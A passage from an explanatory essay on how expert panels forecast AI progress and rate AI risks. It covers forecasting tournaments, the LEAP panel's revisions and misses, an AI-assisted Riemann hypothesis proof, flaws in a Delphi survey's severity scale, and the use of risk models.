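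Over all 38 questions, these differences largely cancelled out. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Some combination of knowledge, skill and effort clearly helped, but among tournament participants a specialist background made no measurable difference to overall accuracy.

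The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the field to the 84th percentile. This is the study's strongest practical result, and organisers can apply it to forecasts they already have.

Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the recent trend. The median forecast showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

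The Brier score shows why rare events flatter a no-change rule. It is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose an attack really has a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who correctly estimates 5% scores 0.0025 if nothing happens, while a rule that always predicts 0% gets a perfect 0. The rule therefore wins on 19 out of 20 such questions. When the attack does happen, the rule scores 1 and the forecaster 0.9025. Over many questions the averages are

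forecaster: 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475

no-change rule: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0500

The forecaster is only slightly better in the long run, and a sample of 38 questions could easily show the opposite. A rule that never predicts a catastrophe can appear very accurate until a catastrophe happens.

### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on the short-range questions to decide whose long-range forecasts to believe. In the tournament's original 2023 report, AI experts gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. If the more accurate forecasters had leaned towards one of these figures, readers would have had some reason to do the same.

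The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Anyone who wants to weight a panel on AI catastrophe by track record therefore has no relevant record to use.

The result might partly reflect a weak test. Thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely, which shrinks correlations. If lasting skill explained a quarter of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant with 169 participants. The test could therefore have missed a modest link, though probably not a strong one.

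*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most concerned about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range, but not for the short range. This makes a better test hard to design, because if two camps expect the same things over the next three years, nothing that happens in those years can show which of them is right about 2100.

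In four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, which wouldn't be scored soon. They also found that people strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Discussion improved answers about the Eiffel Tower within minutes in Navajas and colleagues' experiment, but it barely changed answers about long-range risks in this tournament.

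### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people about once a month for at least three years, so it could show whether experts learn from their mistakes, which a single tournament can't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves, or rounds of questions, in which 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

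Organisers looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies. Burgman and McBride's study found that status is a poor guide to accuracy, and the forecasts the organisers are collecting could show whether the same is true of this panel. Each wave has five or six questions. Experts receive 2,000 dollars for a full year's participation, with extra prizes for accuracy under scoring rules, such as the Brier score, that reward people for stating what they believe. If someone thinks an event has probability p but reports q, their expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

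The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, which is longer than people spend on most questionnaires but less than ten minutes per question.

The respondents still differed from the people invited. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues re-weighted the answers to correct for both gaps, and the main results hardly changed.

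#### How the experts revised

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel answered the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040 and used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

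The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, towards the experts' position. This fits the tournament results, in which superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than experts had. But nobody can score the revision for accuracy, because the organisers told panellists from the start that this question was too subjective to resolve.

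Repeated revisions could still be informative. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now, so a good forecaster's future revisions ought to be unpredictable. One upward revision is compatible with that, but if the panel keeps revising upwards, its earlier forecasts were systematically too low, and readers should adjust for this before the panel does.

Another kind of LEAP question depends on what the panel itself will think later. For example, panellists in the spring of 2026 gave a median chance of 80% that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport. If panellists expect 23% of their colleagues to describe progress as "rapid" in 2030, they are forecasting a poll result, and they could still see almost no chance that "rapid" will come first. Comments below the Forecasting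 Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discuss an error over this kind of framing in one question, which the organisers corrected.

#### Early signs of accuracy

Results are already in for some LEAP forecasts. In late 2025, the panel predicted the best score that any AI model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

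The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below that article, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. The experts were wrong by about three problems, which is a real miss. Calling it a forecast overtaken by five years is also correct, but makes the miss sound larger.

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models: the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% success. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, about eight months later, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

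Each of these comparisons covers a single question, so they don't measure the whole panel's accuracy. They also concern subjects where surprises attract attention, and many of the panel's forecasts on slower-moving subjects, such as electricity use and drug sales, can't be checked until 2027 or later. With those limits in mind, the errors are in the same direction as those in the 2022 tournament.

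### The Riemann hypothesis

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. They answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of the seven original problems in 2000, and mathematicians solved only one in the following 25 years.

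| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle half of experts | 3–20% | 10–50% | 30–81% |

Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. On 20 November 2026, about 14 months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The proof is some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library have verified it.

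The median expert had given a 10% chance of success by the end of 2027. If the chance was constant over time, that implies a chance of about 5% within the first 14 months, so the event was roughly a one-in-20 surprise for the median expert. It was less surprising for the tenth of experts who had given at least 44.5% for 2027.

Like any single outcome, the proof can only favour some forecasters over others. A "yes" resolution would favour someone who said 20% for 2027 over someone who said 3% by almost 7 to 1. For 2040, the middle half of the experts ranged from 30% to 81%, so a "yes" would favour the top of that range over the bottom by only 2.7 to 1.

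#### When does a proof count?

Even that comparison depends on LEAP's rules for a "yes". The Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report that AI, or people who testify to substantial help from AI, found a solution. A majority of five specialist mathematicians must then agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important and probably needed the AI. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the specialists could well agree.

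The timing is less certain. The Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider a solution for a prize until at least two years after it is published in a suitable outlet, and only if mathematicians generally accept it. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". But the institute also expects that reaching rigorous human understanding will be arduous, and it defends the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation.

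If that statement counts as a sufficient report, the 2027 question could resolve as "yes" almost at once. If LEAP's organisers wait for the full prize process, publication in early 2027 would allow a decision in 2029 at the earliest, so the answer would be "no" for 2027 and possibly "yes" for 2030. In the one earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, the award came more than seven years after publication. A similar delay here would make the answer for 2030 "no" as well.

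The same proof can therefore make the same forecaster look very good or very bad:

| Forecast | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert for 2027 (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Median expert for 2030 (20%) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Dan Mayland for 2027 (2%) | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Dan Mayland for 2030 (40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Mayland is a professional superforecaster and one of LEAP's researchers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he almost ruled out 2027 because of the two-year rule, so his 2% was mainly a forecast about an institution's procedures. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, both well above the panel's medians, so a reader who saw only the 2% would have mistaken an unusually optimistic forecaster for a sceptic.

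Others on the panel used the same rule, so the panel's 10% forecast for 2027 reflects beliefs about both what AI can do and how fast mathematicians award prizes. The 2040 forecast better reflects views on capability, because a delay of two or even seven years matters much less over 15 years. A quarter of experts still gave a probability of 30% or less for 2040.

Their written reasons are easier to test than their probabilities. Some low forecasters wrote that AI would need entirely new architectures, or that pattern matching doesn't extend to deep creativity. A mathematician on the panel thought the AI models of 2025 couldn't do this kind of creative work at all. That may have been true of those models, but it was a poor basis for predicting what later models could do. Low forecasters also pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. High forecasters correctly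 thought AI had made that record irrelevant.

Forecasters can predict a result correctly for the wrong reasons. Many high forecasters relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, which press reports later identified as the Navier-Stokes problem. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from another company's model. In September 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledged claims that the Navier-Stokes problem had been settled. If AI did a substantial part of that work, those forecasters may turn out to have had good reasons too.

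Forecasters outside LEAP's panel were also cautious. The forecasting website Metaculus posed a stricter question in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which required an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The 17 people who answered gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance before 2030. The Riemann proof might not meet the independence requirement, because Alpöge guided the search.

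### From capability to damage

The AI benchmarks and the Riemann proof concern what a model can do in a test or in mathematics. A risk panel has to judge how many people will be harmed, which depends only partly on what a model can do.

Suppose a panel estimates a 20% chance that AI models will soon be able to plan a certain attack, a 40% chance that someone will try it if they can, and a 50% chance that defences will fail if someone does. The chance of harm is then 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 4%. Now suppose the right figures were 80%, 10% and 50%. The panel underestimated capability by a factor of four and overestimated attackers' interest by the same factor, so the chance of harm is still 4%. If attackers had been as interested as the panel thought, it would have been 16%.

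Experts have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, but that doesn't justify scaling up a panel's estimate of harm by the same factor. On the tournament's climate questions, forecasters expected too much progress on hydrogen prices and tonnes of carbon captured, which depend on factories, investment and regulation. AI harms also depend on people adopting a technology and on others responding to it, so a panel could overestimate or underestimate them.

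Mayland similarly thinks AI capability grows quickly but takes longer to affect the world. He was more optimistic than the panel about mathematics, but expected driverless cars to provide only 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the median expert's 7.3%. A proof, unlike a ride-hailing service, needs no permits or vehicles. A cyberattack that uses copied software may spread almost as easily as a proof, but an attack that needs a laboratory and trained staff is probably more like driverless cars.

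The underestimates still matter for harms held back mainly by AI's limited capabilities. The panel behind Saeri and colleagues' 21% estimate also gave its answers in late 2025. If its members expected AI to progress as slowly as LEAP's experts did, one of their assumptions is already out of date, though the estimate itself has not yet been tested. If organisers asked panellists which capabilities they expect and by when, readers could see which estimates need revising after a surprise like the Riemann proof, without reconvening the panel.

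The benefit of pooling judgments is more likely to carry over to questions about harm, because it appeared in both the reef study and the tournament, and individual mistakes can cancel out on any subject. But taking the median of the tournament's forecasts does not correct a mistake that most of the panel shares, and both groups in the tournament shared one about AI benchmarks.

A better test would use forecasts of harm itself. Murphy and colleagues include AI incidents among the subjects that LEAP covers, and any risk panel could add questions about harms such as reported losses from voice-cloning fraud over the next six months. Scores on these questions would at least reflect how well panellists account for attackers, victims and defences. They would be most useful for common harms, because rare ones give little feedback. If one panellist gives each of a series of independent disasters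 a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance, about 73 disasters in a row would have to not happen before the record favoured the first panellist by 20 to 1.

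## Large surveys that rate AI risks and governance measures

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gives a 21% estimate that nobody can check against events until 2030. For now, readers have to judge the estimate by who answered, how they understood the questions, and whether the answers are consistent with one another. The panellists' written comments include some of the sharpest criticism of the study.

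The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Panellists estimated the severity of each risk with no new AI safeguards and with reasonable ones. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors are to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor is for dealing with it.

### Who answered

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, whom they found through conferences, publications, referrals and nominations by other participants, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, and their response rate is unknown because nobody could count how many people saw the call. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance, and 84% of the panel had both.

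Panel members came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Three members were in Latin America and two were in Africa. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at leading AI companies.

Panellists rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so each severity question was answered by fewer people than the "272 experts" in the study's title. Lack of transparency in AI systems had 163 raters, weapons and cyberattacks had 84, and environmental harm had only 34. The average panellist claimed relevant knowledge of more than eight of the 24 areas. Some people in this field are generalists, but nobody tested the claims.

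Averages from small groups are unstable. Under the more optimistic scenario, the panel still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, including environmental harm at 12%. If two of the 34 people who rated environmental harm had said 50%, the average without them would have been 9.6%, and only four risks would have been above 10%.

Letting people choose their subjects also makes it harder to compare risks, because a different group rated each one. If people who study weapons are more pessimistic than people who study privacy, weapons will look worse than privacy even if an impartial observer would rate the two equally. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. They chose specialists because they thought generalist forecasters lacked the knowledge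 to tell 24 technical risks apart. Asking every panellist to rate the same two or three risks, in addition to their chosen subjects, would have shown whether some groups give higher ratings in general.

### What happened between the rounds

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, panellists saw histograms of the group's ratings and read one another's comments, which appeared below a summary written by an AI model. In all, 214 people (79%) completed every round.

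The survey software filled in each person's earlier answers. This saved a lot of work in a very long questionnaire, but it also made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged. The AI summaries may have had some influence too. One panellist quoted a summary's line about whether AI systems have real goals and wrote a long rebuttal of it.

Saeri and colleagues give no figures for how far the answers moved, but the panellists' comments show that some did. After reading other people's reasons, one panellist raised the vulnerability of schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly", and another changed several scores after deciding that many severe scenarios start with companies cutting corners to stay ahead. Others kept their ratings. One wrote "I stand by my prior estimates" and couldn't see how overreliance on AI could cause only negligible harm when lawyers had already filed briefs with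 invented content.

The researchers selected these comments for being clear, concrete and different from one another, so they can't be counted as votes for or against the procedure. A table of first-round and third-round averages would be much more useful, because without one a reader can't tell whether the panel agreed from the start, was persuaded by good arguments, or moved its ratings towards the middle of a histogram.

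### The main results

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity. The number of raters for each risk is the number of panellists who claimed expertise in it.

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
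| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means AI developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. It has the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe is 4.9 points lower, so its remaining points must have been higher up the scale on average. Someone planning for a typical bad outcome would rank the two equally, while someone worried about the worst case would put dangerous capabilities first.

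Even that second ranking is uncertain, because each of the two averages has an interval of about 4.8 points either side. If separate groups had rated the two risks, the uncertainty in the gap would be √(4.8² + 4.8²), or about 6.8 points, so the gap could be from −2 to 12. Many people probably rated both, which would narrow this range somewhat. The same calculation for dangerous capabilities and false information gives a gap of 2 to 15 points. The panel therefore saw a greater chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities than from false information, but the order of the risks in between is mostly noise.

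The most widely repeated finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The count is uncertain, partly because the interval for false information, one of the 18, starts at 8.9%. Saeri and colleagues also say that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% level, which they describe as a reference for comparing risks, not an objective threshold.

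They also found that panellists, on average, gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. An average of 5% may mean that nearly everyone said about 5%, or that one person in ten said 50% and the rest said zero. According to the researchers, panellists disagreed most about these extreme outcomes. The format may also have raised the averages, since a person dividing 100 points among five boxes may put a few in the last box just to be safe. Publishing medians alongside the means would help separate these explanations.

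#### How the averages were misread

International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) treated the panel's average probability of 21.5% as a share of its members, with a headline claim that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The average would be the same if every member had said 21.5%, and then all of them would have thought a catastrophe possible and none would have thought it likely. The headline also left out the catastrophe, since AI could develop dangerous capabilities without those capabilities killing a million people.

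Readers of the study's own website could easily make the same mistake. MIT's *Severity & Concern* describes the bars in one chart as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", although panellists didn't choose a single level.

The panel's figures for individual risks should also not be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap a great deal and the panel gave no estimate of how. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers advise against combining them. If an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, that could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between companies might be the reason the model was on sale. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. In the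 extreme case of overlap, where every catastrophe on the list is part of the same disaster, the overall chance is no higher than that of the most likely risk, 21.5%.

### What would count as a catastrophe?

The top level of the scale begins at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of financial loss, among other harms. If these are equally bad, one death is equivalent to a loss of 100,000 dollars. At lower levels the ratio is different. Level 3 ends at 99 deaths or 100 million dollars, which is about a million dollars per death, and level 4 ends at a million deaths or 10 billion dollars, which is 10,000 dollars per death. On this scale, a disaster that killed 900,000 people would rank one level below a 100-billion-dollar loss in which nobody died.

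Many of the risks would therefore most easily count as catastrophic through financial losses, so news reports that mention only the million deaths are misleading. Saeri and colleagues accept that some panellists may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They adapted the best scale they could find and tested it on six experts, who talked through their answers. They think developing a better scale would require a separate Delphi study.

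#### One loss or many?

The scale also doesn't make clear whether the 100 billion dollars has to come from one event. One panellist wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed "the $20b per year catastrophic economic impact level". That figure isn't on the scale, so the panellist had presumably divided 100 billion dollars by five years, which is reasonable for a question about harm over a five-year period. On that reading, the catastrophe is already under way and the right answer is close to 100%, while someone imagining a single devastating attack might say 5%.

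The $20 billion figure also appears in published comments on scams, false information and discrimination. The comments carry no identifiers, so they could come from several people or from one person who commented repeatedly. Even a few people adding up losses in this way could raise the average considerably. If ten of the 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks did so and gave a 90% chance of catastrophe, the other 74 would need to average only about 12% to produce the published 21%.

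This wording problem is probably the most serious flaw in the headline figures. One sentence specifying whether to count single events or five-year totals would have fixed it.

#### Compared with what?

One panellist pointed out that a harm can involve AI without AI having made it worse. The panellist gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some of them die waiting. But the alternative may be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get. The panellist asked whether to count all of these deaths or only those that the alternative would have prevented.

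Vasco Grilo made a similar point in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), an announcement by one of the study's lead researchers. Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would barely change, AI may not have increased the risks, and may only be associated with them because people are building it into everything.

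For example, suppose cybercrime would cost the world $150 billion over some period without AI and costs $170 billion with it, and attackers use AI in crimes that account for $120 billion of that total. A panellist who counts every loss involving AI will rate the harm as "catastrophic". One who counts only the extra harm will get $20 billion, which falls in the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic".

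Grilo's question alone wouldn't show whether AI causes the catastrophes. If the chance of catastrophe from all sources were the same as the chance from AI, AI might cause every catastrophe or merely be present in each one. The panel would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a world without AI. Such a world is hard to imagine, but a government needs that estimate to judge how much harm a restriction on AI could prevent.

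The scale also leaves out benefits, which economists would normally subtract from harms. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work to AI, their $100 billion in lost income would count as catastrophic harm, even in a future where most people were much better off.

### Two short scenarios

Saeri and colleagues described each scenario in a single sentence. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The researchers deliberately kept this description vague because they thought a more specific one, such as a percentage of national income, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning even experts couldn't judge. They acknowledge that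 panellists may therefore have imagined different policies.

The comments suggest that this happened. One person who rated the risk of AI pursuing its own goals said that much of the reduction came from slowing AI progress, which many governments would not consider pragmatic. Another, writing about power centralisation, assumed that the mitigations would cover safety but not competition between companies, so they expected the mitigations to do little. A third objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nobody economises on safety at a nuclear plant.

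Mitigations lowered the mean severity rating of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. This range is narrow for problems as different as toxic content and autonomous weapons, so panellists may partly have applied a standard reduction. One panellist noticed that they tended to lower estimates by about five points, and wondered "how much cognitive bias" there was in choosing such a round number.

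The chance of catastrophe fell by the most percentage points for the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons: these risks may be easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or a high number may have more room to fall. Their design can't distinguish between these reasons, so the drop from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks shouldn't be read as the measured effect of a policy.

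The two scenarios are also not forecasts. The panel didn't say how likely it considered each one, so it gave no overall figure for weapons and cyberattacks. A reader who thinks there is a 70% chance of pragmatic mitigations would combine the panel's two figures as 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 21%, or about 15%.

### Why worry and severity differ

In a separate question, all 272 panellists chose from the full list up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Nearly three-quarters of the panel did not choose the top risk, although its share was about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had picked three at random.

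The two lists have a lot in common, but competitive dynamics tied for first in severity and isn't among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may react more to vivid risks outside their own field, or care about things that the severity scale doesn't capture.

The comments support the second explanation, at least for some people. One panellist deliberately left out very likely risks that institutions would probably learn to handle, such as data leaks, and chose overreliance because it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", which would make it very hard to reverse. Another chose the loss of human autonomy partly because they expected people to neglect it. These are good reasons to work on a problem, but a problem that is neglected or hard to reverse is not necessarily severe within five years.

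The two lists therefore measure different things, and organisers lose information if they publish only one. The concern list can't provide a probability, but it has an advantage for comparing risks with one another. The same 272 people considered every risk, so the comparison isn't affected by differences between 24 separate groups.

### Who is vulnerable and who should act

The panel rated AI users and the public the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that supply computing power and data had a median of 2 for most risks. Governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) and developers of general-purpose AI models had median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks, while affected members of the public had 2 or 3.

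The opposite result would have been surprising, but the panellists weren't neutral. Of the 227 who gave an employer, 21 worked for government bodies or leading AI companies, which belong to the two groups that the panel held most responsible. No one joined the panel simply as a member of the public.

Saeri and colleagues report that agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale. Panellists reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of actor and risk with a median vulnerability of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. The definition of consensus explains part of this. It requires 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and a majority to be exactly on it. That majority is defined as more than 60% in the paper but more than 50% in the supplement.

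The median can be 5, the top of the scale, only if more than half the answers are 5, so a median of 5 always meets the 50% condition. A median in the middle of the scale may not meet it. If 30 people say 2, 40 say 3 and 30 say 4, everybody is within one point of the median, but there is no consensus because only 40% chose the median itself. If 55 people say 5, 37 say 4 and eight say 1, the result counts as a consensus under the looser rule, even though eight people disagree completely.

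Some disagreements were about what the words meant. One panellist rated governance bodies as "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that a judge isn't responsible for crimes the way a criminal is, and that a regulator's job is to hold others responsible. Most of the panel gave regulators a high score, presumably because they thought regulators should do that job, so the two sides may not disagree about anything a regulator should do.

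#### Hotels and the Red Cross

Labels also affected the sector ratings. The panel saw the information sector, national security and finance as the most vulnerable, and agreed almost unanimously that accommodation was among the least vulnerable. The full name of that category was "Accommodation, Food, and Other Services", and its definition included civic, social and religious organisations.

One panellist objected that charities hold data on some of the most vulnerable people in the world. The panellist cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed the personal data of more than 515,000 people, including families separated by war. Most panellists were probably thinking of hotels and restaurants. If so, their near-unanimous rating is good evidence about hotels but provides almost no evidence about charities.

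### From risks to policies

On the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that experts "point to three implications": stronger controls for large risks, enforceable rules instead of voluntary action by developers, and international coordination. But in the paper, Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not ask panellists which mitigations would work, what they would cost or which ones anyone should adopt. The three policies may be sensible, and many panellists would probably support them, but the survey did not measure that support.

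Experts' ratings of a risk and of who is responsible for addressing it are not enough to infer whether they support a particular policy. A panellist could think that AI-assisted cyberattacks are very dangerous and that governments are responsible for dealing with them, but also that the rules under discussion would make things worse. To find out what experts think of a policy, organisers have to ask them about that policy.

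Wording matters here as much as it does for severity. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That majority could consist almost entirely of people who want a modest delay, or it could include a large group who want a ban, and a minister drafting a law would need to know which.

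#### The European Policy Delphi

A Policy Delphi on AI regulation in Europe, run in 2024 and published in December 2025, asked 29 experts directly about policies, including how desirable and how probable they were. It found that the policies panellists wanted were not necessarily the ones they expected to get.

Later events can test the panel's view of what was probable, but not its view of what was desirable. For example, European institutions had presented their digital laws, including the AI Act of 2024, as built to last. In 2025, after the panel had answered, the European Commission proposed loosening some of those rules under pressure from international competition, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus.

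Experts' belief that a policy is unlikely to be adopted is also a poor reason to drop it, because some readers of such a study can change how likely it is. If officials read that experts want independent audits of AI systems but don't expect them, and introduce audits as a result, the study will have been useful as advice even though its forecast was wrong.

The panel had 29 people, so each panellist accounts for about 3.4 percentage points of any result. The study is therefore better for identifying where desirable policies face obstacles than for measuring how many experts support them.

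#### The Millennium Project's 40 rules

The Millennium Project's real-time Delphi was much larger. Its 335 participants, from 65 countries, considered 40 proposed rules for governing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Such systems would affect every country, which is a good reason to ask people in as many as possible. With an average of about five participants per country, the panel could raise objections that a panel from two or three countries would miss, but it was far too small to show what people in any one country think.

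Governments adopt packages of rules, and support for each rule on a long list also doesn't guarantee support for the whole list. If 90% of participants backed each of 40 rules, and each person's objections were unrelated to one another, 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰) would accept all 40, or about five of the 335 participants. In practice, someone who rejects one rule probably rejects similar ones, so more people would accept the full list. The organisers would have to ask about the whole package to find out how many.

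Participants who rate each rule separately also don't have to choose between the rules. They can call licensing, inspections and an international agency all essential without saying which should come first if there is money for only one. Dividing a fixed budget among the rules would take them more effort, but it would show their order of priority.

### What a bank could take from the survey

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study by Saeri and colleagues and reviewed its design, but did not influence data collection or analysis. A bank is also a good test of how useful the answers are to someone who has to act on them.

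The panel rated finance as highly vulnerable to fraud and scams, to security holes in AI systems, and to failures of those systems. A bank's risk manager could reasonably use these ratings to decide what to examine first. The panellists' comments might be even more useful. One described how an outage at an outside supplier could disable a bank's fraud detection, a risk the manager can check against the bank's own contracts. The disagreements would also help, because a risk that specialists rate very differently probably deserves more investigation before anyone buys a product to deal with it.

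Suppose the manager then has to decide how much money to set aside for AI-assisted fraud next year. The bank needs to know how many attacks to expect, what share will succeed and how much each will cost. The survey doesn't provide these figures, and a panel's estimate of the chance of a worldwide loss above 100 billion dollars by 2030 can't be converted into a number of frauds at one bank, even if the estimate is perfectly calibrated. The manager would have to start with the bank's own records and ask a few people who know them well much narrower questions.

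## Small panels that supply numbers for risk models

Multiplying the three figures the bank's risk manager needed gives the expected loss for the year. A risk model works the same way, using a chain or network of steps from an AI capability to a harm, with a probability or quantity at each step. Where no records exist, a small panel can supply the missing numbers.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has developed a detailed method for doing this. In its models of cybercrime, the expected damage per year is

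number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups might each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success, for a total of $200 million a year. If AI attracts 20 more groups and raises the other figures to 25 attempts, a 7% success rate and $2.2 million per success, the total becomes $462 million. No factor rises by more than 40%, but the total damage more than doubles. Someone rating "AI-assisted cybercrime" from 1 to 5 has to estimate this combined effect without calculating it.

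### The six steps

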